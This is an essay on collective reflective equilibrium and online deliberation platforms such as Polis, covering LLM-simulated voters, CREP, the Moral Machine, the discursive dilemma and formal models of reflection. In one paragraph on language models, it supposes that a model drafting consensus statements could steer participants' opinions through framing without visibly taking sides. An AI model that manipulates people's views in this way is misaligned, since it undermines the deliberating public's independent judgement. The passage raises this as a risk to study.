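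Small samples worked well in simulations. Chooi and colleagues had GPT-5 mini play 100 people with varied backgrounds, write a statement for each, and rank all the statements from each person's point of view. They then used different methods to choose a statement, with data from only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. They scored each choice by the smallest ε at which no group could block it, so lower is better. For abortion, the Schulze method scored 0.011 and a veto method scored 0.001. Both scores are low, so the argument against Schulze rests more on the choices its rules permit than on poor results in these simulations. Choosing the statement with the most first-place rankings scored 0.087, worse than choosing at random.

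The researchers also asked the model to write a common statement itself, and then repeated the test with only conservative participants:

| How the abortion statement was chosen | Mixed population | Conservatives only |
|---|---|---|
| Veto method | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Model wrote it, knowing only the topic | 0.010 | 0.278 |
| Model wrote it, with descriptions of 20 participants | 0.003 | 0.107 |
| Random statement | 0.061 | 0.175 |

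A score of 0.278 could mean, for example, that 70% of participants agreed that almost 58% of the alternatives were better. The model seems to have used a general estimate of what Americans would accept, which was badly wrong for this group. Describing the participants to it only partly solved the problem. On healthcare, however, the model did better than chance with conservatives even when given only the topic. A model also simulated the participants, so real conservatives might have reacted differently.

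### Summaries, moderation and predicted votes

Language models can also do more routine work on platforms like Polis. According to Fish and colleagues, a 2023 position paper by Polis's makers covered finding topics, summarising, moderating, routing, identifying consensus and predicting votes. The makers experimented with predicting votes but didn't test summaries systematically. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) suggested that participants could also question a model about the topic or other people's views, as they would an expert.

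In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) describe models that summarise thousands of contributions, translate between languages and help people put their views into words. Automated moderation is already common on the web. Google's Perspective API, for example, checks comments for abuse. The cost of running a model for a given task has fallen about tenfold a year, so having a model read every contribution is no longer expensive.

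A model could save conveners a lot of moderation work by flagging duplicates and suggesting how to split statements that contain two ideas. But a model that rejects too many statements from one side would repeat the mistake on every platform that uses it, whereas a convener with the same bias harms one conversation. It is safer to have the model make suggestions and to publish the statements it rejected.

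*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions, 300 on each of ten questions, and had 18 language models summarise them. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. Newer models may do better, but this error is hard to notice because someone who reads only the summary can't tell what is missing.

Predicted votes could fill the empty cells of a vote matrix more accurately than Polis's column averages do. In the abortion study, GPT-4o correctly identified the higher of two ratings 86.7% of the time. But accuracy doesn't answer Grossi's objection to attributing opinions to people who never expressed them. A more sensible use is to predict which statements would be most informative for a participant to vote on, and then ask for those votes.

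### Whether anyone can check the result

Grossi objects more generally to using language models in democratic decisions. He argues that people should be able to replicate the computation behind a result, which isn't feasible with a language model because it has so many parameters. Without replication, nobody can justify the result to a participant who asks for an explanation. When the stakes are high, he would therefore choose a simpler algorithm even if it performed worse. He doesn't object to using models for translation or for frequent, low-stakes decisions.

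Anyone with suitable hardware can rerun a language model whose weights are public, but that would only produce the text again, without showing why a participant's objection was left out. K-means is a far simpler method, and with a full record, a patient person could trace why it put them in a particular group. But even simple algorithms aren't always replicable in practice. Gelauff couldn't recover Polis's k-means opinion groups from the published votes.

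Fish and colleagues suggest checking the output instead. Participants would vote on the model's list alongside statements by other participants, and the list would stand only if the votes on participants' statements revealed no unfairly treated group. Otherwise, the convener could fall back on a list chosen by ordinary votes. This answers the worry about lost minority views well, because a minority whose view was missing could submit it and show how many people support it. The difficulty, again, is getting enough people to vote on the same statements.

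In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026), Beth Simone Noveck similarly says that summaries should be faithful to what people said, preserve disagreement, let readers trace each claim to its evidence, and give the people they describe a way to challenge them. On Polis, a claim that residents want better traffic flow could link to the statements and vote counts behind it. These links would let readers catch false claims, though they wouldn't explain how the model wrote the summary.

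The possibility that the models steer opinion is harder to rule out. Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups moved towards a position more often when the machine's statements favoured it, and found no significant relationship. The estimate was slightly positive, though, so a small effect is possible. The test also measured only which side a statement favoured, and a model could influence people without taking sides, for instance by consistently framing moral questions in terms of costs and benefits and leaving out rights. Participants can't vote for any of the 60 drafts that the models discarded, although they can vote against a statement they dislike.

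For high-stakes questions, the most defensible arrangement is for models to write drafts and for people to choose among them with actual votes, counted by a simple published rule. This would satisfy most of Grossi's demand, since anyone could recount the votes. Publishing all the drafts and letting participants add their own would also limit the model's control over the options.

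## Reflective equilibrium for a public instead of one person

An individual reaches reflective equilibrium by revising their judgements and principles in light of each other until they fit together. Applying the idea to a public requires deciding whose judgements to include and who does the revising.

### Three things the phrase can mean

"Collective reflective equilibrium" can mean that each person reaches their own equilibrium and somebody looks for what the results have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this idea with the later Rawls, who hoped that utilitarians, Kantians and religious believers could accept the same political principles for different reasons. In the earlier example about meat, Ana and Cleo might want factory farms banned for different reasons. If both still wanted the ban after thinking everything through, each would have a justification she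 accepted. That would be a very strong result, but nobody finishes thinking everything through, and people who got close might still disagree.

Reflective equilibrium for a public can also mean that a group reasons together until it settles on one set of judgements and principles. Members would have good grounds for accepting the outcome because they would have heard one another's objections, but outsiders would have weaker grounds. Eyal (2026), in *The Scaleup Costs, Size, and Statistics Challenge to Democratic Deliberation*, argues that a forum of 20 or even 200 people is too small to show reliably what a whole population would think after deliberating. An outsider might still find the group's reasons convincing, but then those reasons justify the conclusion, and the group's agreement adds little.

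Finally, it can mean that experts do the reasoning and use the public's judgements as input. If those judgements are good evidence about what is right, the experts' conclusion has better support than one based only on their own judgements. But the public hasn't reasoned its way to the conclusion and may not accept it. A platform like Polis fits this approach most easily, because it produces many judgements and leaves the reasoning to somebody else.

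### Baderin's case for a limited public role

For a book on disadvantage, the philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and professionals who work with them, and described the interviewees as partners. The philosophers and the interviewees would both contribute principles as well as judgements, and Wolff and de-Shalit sometimes suggest that both would help fit the principles and judgements together.

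Baderin (2017) argues in *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?* that this can't work as described. It isn't clear whether the philosopher should first combine everyone's principles, or first make the public's views coherent and then compare them with the philosopher's own. Many people also lack the kind of moral principles that philosophers discuss. Wolff and de-Shalit's interviewees had plenty to contribute about disadvantage, but they often blurred distinctions the theory depended on, such as that between having a resource and being able to use it.

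Where people do have principles, their judgements about particular cases may contradict them. Baderin cites a study by Freiman and Nichols in which people rejected the principle that anyone can deserve extra rewards for lucky talents, but people tended to think that particular individuals who performed better only because of natural talent did deserve more. Somebody has to decide which answer to revise. Baderin thinks that philosophers do have the skill of seeing how principles bear on cases, so asking everyone to do this amounts to asking them to become philosophers.

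Baderin adds that Wolff and de-Shalit didn't follow their own description. The interviews led them to add one item to their list of important capabilities, the ability to communicate in the local language, but more often they reinterpreted what people told them to fit categories they already had.

Baderin doesn't want philosophers to work alone. A judgement about a case can test a principle only if it doesn't come from that principle. Philosophers know which theory each answer would help, and some have built careers on one of the theories. Baderin cites research suggesting that Judith Jarvis Thomson's principles shaped her judgements about cases of self-sacrifice. Scientists have a similar problem when they classify their own observations, so they give the job to someone who doesn't know what the experiment is supposed to show. On Baderin's account, the public can do this job for philosophy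 by judging particular cases, while the philosopher supplies the principles and does the revising.

Baderin argues that order effects sway philosophers about as much as other people, which answers the objection that philosophers' judgements are more considered because they think harder about cases. Practice builds expertise only with clear feedback, which nobody gets on a thought experiment. Researchers can also improve the public's judgements by explaining the case, testing whether people understood it and leaving out the answers of those who didn't. If people disagree, the philosopher starts from the majority's judgement but gives it less weight the more they disagree.

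I find the argument about independence persuasive, but a gap remains.

The person in the age-rationing example revised their own judgement, but when a philosopher sets aside a public judgement, no member of the public has changed their mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this loss of mutual adjustment as a challenge to Baderin's view. Using only judgements about cases also ignores half of what Freiman and Nichols found, since people might, on reflection, have kept the principle about talent and given up the judgements. Baderin is looking for moral truth and deliberately leaves political legitimacy aside, so her argument doesn't settle how a government should use public opinion.

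### Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, propose a procedure for governments. They want policy that is both ethically defensible and politically legitimate, and they think that neither public opinion nor moral theory can provide this alone. The procedure has four steps:

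1. Researchers collect public preferences and screen them. They check that people understood the question and had time to think, that the sample reflects the population, and that the answers don't depend on mood, wording or the order of the questions.
2. Deliberators compare the remaining preferences with several moral theories, along with relevant principles and professional guidelines. A preference gains support with each theory it fits.
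3. Citizens' juries discuss the question where this is feasible. A smaller group of policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and lay people then continues the discussion, with the juries' conclusions as input.
4. The smaller group recommends a policy, which goes into the ordinary democratic process.

The deliberators should drop a preference that most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is. They should also drop a policy that neither the public nor most theories support.

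Rawls's method revises principles as well as judgements, but the collective version mostly leaves moral theories as they are. Its users don't amend utilitarianism, for example, when the public dislikes one of its implications, and the result is a policy on a single topic. This makes the procedure practical, since a transport ministry can use it without waiting for philosophers to agree. But the term "equilibrium" fits only loosely, because most of the adjustment is on one side. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, describes a version in which deliberators sometimes modify the theories too, and admits that it isn't clear how they should decide which to modify.

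Savulescu and colleagues also propose a doubtful correction at the screening step, which is to adjust what people say by looking at what they do. In surveys, fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so. This gap is a good reason not to use the surveys to predict behaviour, but a weaker reason to discount them as moral judgements, because people sometimes act against their own judgement, especially when they are frightened or have a lot at stake. Rawls wanted to exclude judgements made under those conditions.

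### The Moral Machine

Savulescu and colleagues try out their procedure on data about driverless cars. For *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues built an online game in which a driverless car can't avoid killing someone. The player sees what happens if the car stays on course and what happens if it swerves, and clicks on the outcome they think is better. A session has 13 such accidents. The game varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age and sex, and whether they were crossing legally. It collected 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

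For each factor, the researchers calculated how much it changed a character's chance of survival, averaging over everything else. For age, the result was:

**P(spared if young) − P(spared if old) = 0.49**

Players' three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. When a young group faced an old one, they spared the young about three times in four. They had a weaker preference for sparing women over men.

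#### Screening the data

Players chose to take part, and many were men in their twenties and thirties. Savulescu and colleagues find some reassurance in data from the 492,921 players who answered questions about themselves. Age, sex, education, income, politics and religion made little difference and reversed none of the nine preferences. This makes it less likely that the results reflect only the views of young men, but people who seek out a game about fatal crashes may still differ from others of the same age and sex.

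Savulescu and colleagues also note that players gave similar answers whether they saw the accidents as words or pictures. But the choice of options had a much larger effect. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) randomly assigned 2,352 people in the US and UK either to choose which of two groups to save or to make the same choice with a third option, treating the groups equally. When the groups were men and women, 87.7% of people with two options chose to save the women, but 97.9% of those with three chose equal treatment. Large majorities of the three-option group also chose equal treatment on age and social status.

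Bigman and Gray ran another study because people might just have liked an option that didn't mention killing. This time, the third option was for the car to decide whom to kill without considering personal features. On sex, 92.6% still chose it. The main exception was obeying the law, where 53.1% wanted the car to favour law-abiding people. The Moral Machine's forced choices may still show which way people lean when they have to choose, but they are poor evidence that people want cars to choose on these grounds. A careful screen should remove the preferences about sex and status, and probably the one about age, before any philosopher sees them.

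#### Testing the preferences

Savulescu and colleagues keep these preferences and compare them with three moral theories. Utilitarianism favours whatever produces the most well-being. Contractualism, in the simplified form they use, favours the rule people would choose if they didn't know who in the accident they would be. The Kantian view gives everyone equal standing and rejects trading one person's rights for the good of others.

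| Preference | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Kantian view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more lives | Supports | Supports | Rejects | Passes |
| Save women over men | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Fails |
| Save the young over the old | Supports | Supports if the age gap is large | Rejects | Contested |

Contractualism supports saving more lives. Suppose a rescuer can reach either one sailor or five. Someone who doesn't know which of the six they will be has a 5/6 chance of surviving if the rescuer saves the five, but only a 1/2 chance if the rescuer tosses a coin. A strict egalitarian might prefer the coin because it gives all six the same chance, but in a survey that Savulescu and colleagues cite, 107 of 109 people chose to save the larger number.

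The preference for women fails because none of the three theories treats sex as relevant in itself. But players never explained their choices, so nobody knows what they had in mind. *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference* describes a hypothetical society where men vastly outnumber women, with serious social consequences. People there might favour women to correct the imbalance, and a theory could treat that as relevant. Asking people for their reasons would help distinguish such a motive from prejudice.

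Age is harder. A younger person usually has more life ahead, which matters to a utilitarian and to someone who doesn't know which person they will be. But people in related research tended to toss a coin when the difference was small, such as 40 years of life against 41. A German government commission proposed in 2017 that cars should never distinguish between people by age. Awad and colleagues don't think governments must follow the public on age, but they warn of a backlash when a car that ignores age kills a child. The preference for sparing the young was also weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries and stronger in Central and South America, so the result may depend on whether the "public" is one country or the whole world.

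### Who picks the theories, and what happens to dissent

Savulescu and colleagues consider drawing the theories either from principles that are popular with the public, which would help legitimacy, or from those that moral philosophers take seriously after long criticism. They prefer the philosophers' list, with some attention to popularity. This protects minorities from popular prejudice but gives whoever draws up the list a lot of power.

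Counting theories also has the same weakness as counting statements in Polis, where near-duplicates can change the result. Savulescu and colleagues cite research in which people who didn't know which position they would occupy often made nearly the same choices as utilitarians. If that finding holds, then when utilitarianism and contractualism agree about numbers, their agreement is closer to one vote than two. Adding another egalitarian theory to the list could turn a majority into a tie.

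A deliberator can also add considerations until a popular preference passes the test of ethical theory. Savulescu discusses a choice between saving a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old who would each live another 20 years. The public would save the younger one, but utilitarianism gives no reason to, because the benefit is the same. He suggests that the younger person deserves more because they have lived less. He may well be right, but if deliberators look for new arguments only when a popular view is about to fail, the theories do little to test popular views.

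Screening can remove dissent if it does more than check that people understood the question. Savulescu and colleagues expect it to remove some obviously prejudiced views before the comparison with theories begins. But in other research, people preferred to save a person without a disability even when the disability was mild. Screeners who think disability is merely a difference would remove this preference as prejudice, while those who think it makes life worse might keep it. Either way, the screener would have to answer the moral question before the procedure started.

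*Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting* draws on Anderson's historical work on the abolition of slavery to argue that bias is very hard to avoid without input from people in different social positions. The screening panel should therefore include people whose views it might discard. It would be even better to put the objections to the people who hold a view and see whether they keep it. *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* describes a process closer to this, in which 22 Londoners attended up to four two-hour workshops and received balanced information on how hospitals should allocate scarce treatment. A view that survives such a discussion deserves more weight than one recorded with a click, and experts would need a better reason to discard it.

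When the theories conflict, Savulescu and colleagues admit they have no "ready recipe". They suggest giving more weight to theories that reflect public views, and think public attitudes should count for more where reasonable people disagree. The procedure therefore relies most on public data where the theories give the least guidance. For age, it would rely on a preference that largely disappeared when people could choose equal treatment.

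Norman Daniels came to think that theories of justice are too general to settle many disputes about healthcare. As *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* recounts, he and James Sabin instead proposed four conditions for a legitimate decision. Decision-makers must publish their reasons, fair-minded people must be able to see those reasons as relevant, people must be able to challenge the decision, and regulation must enforce the other three conditions. Adding a right of challenge to the procedure of Savulescu and colleagues would let the losing side reopen the question, but deliberators would still need a way to resolve splits.

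### Compared with a referendum

In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu (2026) compare the procedure with referendums, using the example of whether people's responsibility for their own ill health should affect their access to treatment. A referendum lets the public decide directly, but it gives a coarse answer, doesn't record anyone's reasons, and can let a majority mistreat a minority. With surveys, focus groups and citizens' juries, researchers can ask under what conditions responsibility should matter. For example, someone might hold smokers responsible only if they started as adults, which a yes-or-no vote would hide. Tsiakiri and colleagues conclude that the procedure can give a policy stronger substantive legitimacy, meaning it better reflects people's reasons once researchers have screened for bias.

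The procedure gathers more information about what people think than a referendum does. But a voter who loses a referendum knows that their vote counted as much as anyone else's, while a person whose view the experts screened out as biased has no such assurance and may reasonably find the procedure less legitimate. The methods can be combined, since Savulescu and colleagues leave the final decision to the democratic process. Deliberators could use the procedure to write a better proposal and then put it to a vote.

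### Asking people or predicting them

Any equilibrium that real people reach is provisional, because they may later hear a new argument. Rawls also accepted that the course of reflection could affect where someone ends up. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) considered what an extremely advanced AI should aim to do, and imagined it going straight to the end of the process. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains that the AI would work out what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments as fast as it could, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It would act only to the extent that most people, improved in this way, would want the same thing.

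This resembles wide reflective equilibrium without the practical limits. It would correct the ignorance and haste that make an eight-second vote a poor moral judgement, and it would consider far more than three theories. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* adds that the AI would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole and look for desires that converge. Disagreement would limit what the AI does, so the AI wouldn't have to impose one side's view.

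But deliberation may have no single endpoint to predict. Someone who first hears that rationing by age treats everyone alike over a lifetime might accept it, then make an exception for people who are already old. Someone who first hears how it would affect people who are already old might reject it for good. If the order of arguments matters even in the long run, the AI would have to choose an order, and that choice could decide the result.

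The AI's prediction would also be hard to check. A platform that predicts how someone would vote can check by asking them. But nobody has carried out the unlimited reflection that Yudkowsky describes, so there is no real answer to compare with the AI's. If a person objected to the outcome, the AI could always reply that they would agree if they knew more. Arbital recommends the idea only to people who are extremely confident that they can make an AI pursue such a complicated goal.

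Researchers could test a more modest version by having a model predict what a citizens' jury will conclude, and why, and then comparing the prediction with what the jurors decide after several days of discussion. Success would show only that the model can predict the results of a few days of reflection, but that would be useful to know before anyone relied on it to predict the results of longer reflection.

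## What a platform would need to support reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium happens in people's heads, so a platform can only make it easier and record the results. To help people test their judgements and principles against each other, and against rival theories and facts, a platform would need at least the seven features below. Polis has few of them, because its makers had a different purpose.

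| What the method needs | What Polis does |
|---|---|
| Separate judgements from principles | Handles every statement in the same way |
| Record which statements support or contradict each other | Stores no links between statements |
| Show people the conflicts in their own answers | Shows how their votes compare with other people's |
| Let people revise | Doesn't bring a statement back after the person has voted on it |
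| Keep reasons | Accepts a reason as a new statement, but doesn't attach it to the vote it explains |
| Bring in rival theories and facts | Leaves this to conveners and to whoever submits statements |
| Have a rule for stopping | Stops when the convener closes voting, or when the participant leaves or runs out of statements |

Judgements are hard to separate from principles because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people hold considered judgements at every level of generality, so a platform can't sort the two by how general they are. A judgement is something the person thinks, while a principle is a possible summary of their outlook. "Killing animals for food is wrong" could be either, since someone might be sure of it or might be trying it out to see whether it explains their other views, and an "agree" button records the same thing in both cases.

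A platform should ask people how confident they are in their judgements, but it should not discard the hesitant ones. Rawls proposed discarding them, but the encyclopedia gives a good reason to keep them. Someone with far-right views may feel some pull towards equality and liberty without being confident about either, and discarding those judgements would remove what was most likely to change the person's mind.

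Polis's design leaves statements unlinked. Grossi classes them as "independent inputs" and contrasts them with two alternatives. On LiquidFeedback, another deliberation platform, one proposal can refer to another, for instance to improve it. A platform could also require a fixed format, such as premises followed by a conclusion. Such structure makes contributions easier to analyse but limits how people can express themselves.

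A platform that banned factual claims would keep out discoveries that can overturn principles. *Reflective equilibrium: conception, formalization, application* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes an example that the philosopher Manuel Cordes takes from British law. The double jeopardy principle barred courts from re-examining a case. Once DNA testing became available, the principle clashed with people's convictions about particular cases, and the law changed.

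### The discursive dilemma

Suppose a platform had all seven features and everyone used them well. Each person's answers would then be consistent, but the group's might not be. Take three people and two moral premises that together entail a ban on factory farming:

| | Factory farming wrongs animals | The law should forbid whatever wrongs animals | The law should forbid factory farming |
|---|---|---|---|
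| Hana | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Ivan | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Jo | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| **Majority** | **Agree** | **Agree** | **Disagree** |

Ivan thinks factory farming wrongs animals, but that the law shouldn't forbid every wrong to animals. Jo thinks the law should forbid every wrong to animals, but that factory farming isn't one. Both oppose a ban on factory farming. Hana accepts both premises and supports the ban. Each person's views are consistent, yet a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the ban that follows from them.

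Moen, in *Collectivizing Public Reason*, traces this problem back to the mathematician Poisson in 1837. The philosopher Philip Pettit named it the discursive dilemma, and in 2002 he and Christian List proved that it isn't peculiar to majority voting. When statements are logically connected like these, no procedure can do all of the following:

- accept any consistent and complete set of answers from each person
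- give everyone's answers equal weight
- decide each statement only by the votes on it, with the same rule for every statement
- always give the group a consistent and complete set of answers.

A list of consensus statements can fail in the same way. Suppose 300 people vote, with 100 sharing the views of each of the three, and the views are spread evenly across two opinion groups. In both groups, 67% agree with each of these statements: factory farming wrongs animals, the law should forbid whatever wrongs animals, and the law should not forbid factory farming. Each statement has a group-informed consensus score of about 0.44, so all three could top the list, and a minister who read it would learn that the public holds three views that can't all be true.

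Raising the bar for consensus helps only up to a point. If *k* statements can't all be true, every consistent voter rejects at least one of them. Average support for the *k* statements is therefore at most

**(k − 1) / k**

and they can't all exceed that level. This is 67% for three statements and 90% for ten. A convener who published only statements with more than 90% support could therefore rule out any contradiction among ten or fewer of them, provided that everyone had voted on them all and voted consistently. But such a list might be nearly empty. Moen raises the same objection to supermajority rules in general, which avoid contradictions by leaving the group without a view.

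### Ways out and what they cost

A group can vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows. Hana, Ivan and Jo would then adopt the ban and could give their reasons to anyone who asked. Moen cites research suggesting that this procedure is better than voting on the conclusion at reaching decisions for sound reasons. The drawback is that the group would adopt a ban that two of its three members oppose.

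A group that votes only on reasons can even reject a proposal that all its members support. Moen imagines three regions of Belgium that all want a common currency, one for lower transaction costs, another for lower inflation and the third for lower interest rates. Each region rejects the other two reasons, so every reason loses by two votes to one and the group turns down the currency.

Voting on premises also tempts people to misreport their views. If Ivan cares most about stopping the ban, he can deny that factory farming wrongs animals, although he believes it does. His vote and Jo's would then defeat the premise and, as a result, the ban.

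Voting only on the conclusion is quicker and can't produce a contradiction. The group rejects the ban, but it can't say why, because a majority accepts each premise. The reason matters for what a government does next. If most opponents reason like Ivan, it might look for ways to improve farms without a ban, but if they reason like Jo, they don't think there is any wrong to correct. The US Supreme Court handles this by having the justices vote on the outcome and then assigning one member of the majority to write the justification. As Moen points out, the other justices in the majority may each have had a different reason, so the written justification might reflect only one person's view.

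The remaining option is to show people the contradiction and let them deliberate again. Moen defends this option, which Pettit developed. People who must find reasons together have an incentive to share what they know and to look for reasons others could accept. They can also reword the statements. Ivan might accept "The law should forbid *serious* wrongs to animals", and Jo might then explain which wrongs she thinks would count as serious.

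Even if nobody is persuaded, people can see which votes would have to change to make the group consistent. One way to choose is to find the consistent set of answers that requires the fewest changes in total across everyone's answers. In the example, this produces a three-way tie. Any two of Hana, Ivan and Jo differ on two answers, so adopting any one person's set takes four changes, and every other consistent set takes at least five. If the group won't give up its majority view on the ban, that rules out Hana's set, but Ivan's and Jo's remain tied.

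Deliberating again takes time, and it can make people hold back. Moen accepts that publicity leads people to offer reasons they expect others to share, whether or not those reasons persuaded them. The philosopher Kevin Vallier objects that people in a diverse society should be free to appeal to their own convictions. Moen replies that individuals still can, and that only the group has to find shared reasons.

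I think Moen is right about groups that have to act together, and deliberating again is also the only one of the three options that lets people reconsider. But Moen counts it as a success when someone changes a vote to make the group consistent, even if their view hasn't changed. That may be a reasonable political compromise, but it isn't a considered judgement about farming. A platform using this method should keep people's earlier votes and ask those who changed their votes whether they had also changed their minds.

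### A formal model of one person's reflection

Software can't look for conflicts without a precise account of what it means for judgements and principles to fit. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, provide one. Their model starts with a fixed pool of sentences, including the negation of each, and a list of which sentences imply which. A simulated person has a set of *commitments*, the sentences they accept, and a *theory*, a consistent set of principles from the same pool. Three measures determine how good a combination is:

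- *Account* is how well the theory fits the commitments. It falls when the theory contradicts a commitment, fails to imply one, or implies something the person doesn't accept.
- *Systematicity* is higher when fewer principles imply more sentences.
- *Faithfulness* is how well the current commitments preserve the ones the person started with. Dropping or reversing an original commitment lowers it, but adding new ones doesn't.

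If C is the current set of commitments, C₀ the original set and T the theory, the overall score is

**Z = α₁ · account(C, T) + α₂ · systematicity(T) + α₃ · faithfulness(C, C₀)**

where the three weights add up to 1. The software picks the theory that scores best with the current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. This always ends, because there are finitely many combinations and the score never falls.

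Beisbart and colleagues demonstrate the model on seven abstract sentences. These sentences about animals have the same logical structure:

1. "Causing an animal pain is always wrong."
2. "Using an animal is permissible if it could save human lives, and wrong if it is only for entertainment."
3. "Painful farming is wrong."
4. "Painful experiments on monkeys are wrong, even if they could save human lives."
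5. "Bullfighting is wrong."
6. "Painful experiments on mice are permissible if they could save human lives."
7. "Painless experiments on animals are permissible if they could save human lives."

Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. Suppose Lena starts out accepting 3 to 7. Her views are consistent, but no single principle covers them. Using weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the software proceeds as follows:

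1. It chooses sentences 2 and 3 as her theory. Sentences 1 and 7 would score equally well, so it picks between the two pairs at random.
2. It changes her commitments to match. She now accepts sentence 2 and gives up her objection to experiments on monkeys.
3. It drops sentence 3 from the theory, because one principle is simpler than two.
4. It drops sentence 3 from her commitments as well, since her theory no longer implies it.
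5. It tries both kinds of change again, finds no improvement and stops.

Lena begins by condemning painful farming and painful experiments on monkeys. She ends up accepting the experiments and holding no view on painful farming. If the random choice had gone the other way, she would have ended with sentence 1, condemning painful farming and all painful experiments. The same starting point can therefore lead to opposite equilibria.

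Most people would probably rather keep a second principle than stop objecting to painful farming. The model drops the objection because these weights favour simplicity so strongly. Beisbart and colleagues see the need to choose weights as a useful result. Brandt doubted that reflection does more than tidy up people's prejudices, and in the model that depends on how much weight faithfulness gets. But there is no agreed way to set the weights, so a platform should use a model like this only to suggest revisions to people.

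From 500 random starting points, the procedure reached the best possible score by its own standard 95% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases, the theory also implied all of the person's commitments and nothing else. Varying the weights instead gave figures of 88% and 65%.

Real conversations would be much harder to model. The model takes the links between sentences as given and treats every commitment as equally firm. It covers only narrow reflective equilibrium, although background facts can enter through the list of which sentences imply which others. A person can accept a sentence, reject it or leave it open, so seven sentences allow 3⁷ = 2,187 sets of commitments. A hundred sentences allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷, far too many to search exhaustively.

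### Whether different people converge

Simulations suggest that a platform shouldn't simply wait for reflection to bring everyone to agreement. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated groups of ten people who sort cases one at a time. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, and each person has a rule consisting of a central example and a limit on how far a case may differ from it. When a person's intuition about a case conflicts with their rule, they can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the central example or change the limit.

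The researchers designed the model so that every individual would reach an equilibrium, but when the ten people started with different rules, they usually reached nearly ten different equilibria. Starting with the same rule reduced the differences but didn't eliminate them. People diverged more when they had more intuitions, because each intuition could create a conflict that different people resolved differently. The number of equilibria stayed low only when people also tended to resolve conflicts in the same way, considered the same features most important, had the same number of intuitions, and met the cases in the same order.

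Platforms control this order. If the simulation's results hold for real people, two Polis participants with the same outlook could reach different conclusions partly because they saw different cards first.

Other simulations are more encouraging. Brun and colleagues summarise a study in which Andreas Freivogel used their model to compare pairs of simulated people before and after reflection. Different starting points seldom led to identical views, but the two contradicted each other much less often after reflection and their views moved somewhat closer together. These findings are compatible with Baumgaertner and Lassiter's result because they counted only identical equilibria as agreement.

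Neither of these studies let people talk to each other. In a later model by Baumgaertner and Lassiter, people announce how they classified each case, and others use the announcements to break ties between their own intuition and their rule. *Precedent and Interpersonal Convergence in the Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares four networks, ranging from no contact to everyone hearing everyone else. More contact made the group more likely to settle on one equilibrium but didn't guarantee it. This agreement may also depend on who announces first, so it is weaker evidence that the shared view is right than agreement people reach separately.

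People might also agree on a policy without agreeing on a moral theory, as Rawls hoped. In *Pluralism, Consensus, and Justification*, Lohse simulated societies to see when this happens. Agreement across the whole society required excluding from public debate worldviews that conflicted with the constitution and even those that were neutral about it. Lohse notes that this exclusion could be illiberal. Agreement among parts of society was easier to achieve.

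The philosopher Folke Tersman suggests increasing agreement by excluding disputed judgements from the starting point of the process. As Brun and colleagues describe his view, a judgement that equally competent people reject isn't a considered judgement. A platform could easily apply this rule, since it has data on which statements divide people. But it would then discard the judgements people most wanted to discuss, and, as Tersman admits, starting from fewer judgements leaves more choices open.

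These simulated people are all far simpler than real ones, so the results are weak evidence of how often a real public would converge. But they do show that careful, consistent people can reflect and still disagree. A platform should therefore let each person stop when their own views have settled, and report the different positions people reach.

### Parts that already exist

No existing tool has all seven features, but several have some. An *argument map* is a diagram with arrows showing which claims support or attack others. For the ban, the map would have "The law should forbid factory farming" at the top and the two premises below it, joined to show that they support the ban only together. Evidence about pain might appear below "Factory farming wrongs animals," beside the objection that animals have no rights. The map would record the links that Polis lacks and keep reasons next to the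 claims they support.

Bernreiter and colleagues list three options for drawing the arrows: a moderator, the participants, or software that extracts arguments from text. Moderators can be biased, participants may not want to do the work, and software makes mistakes. Whichever option a platform chooses, participants should be able to challenge an arrow.

Bernreiter and colleagues use a simple map of this kind, which shows only attacks, to derive the viewpoints they match to people's votes. They assume that each participant would reach one of these viewpoints given enough time to think. The software calculates what share of the statements a person approved appear in each viewpoint, and treats the best match as a guess at where that person's reflection would lead.

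This comes close to estimating a reflective equilibrium from votes, but the software never asks participants whether the estimate is right. The most common ballot in the Canadian example shows why asking would be worthwhile. Thirty-three people approved only the statement that a party's share of seats should reflect its share of the vote. That statement doesn't answer an objection elsewhere on the ballot, that opinions in such systems are too divided for anything to get done. These voters may have had a good reply, or the objection might have changed their minds. A platform could find out by showing it to them.

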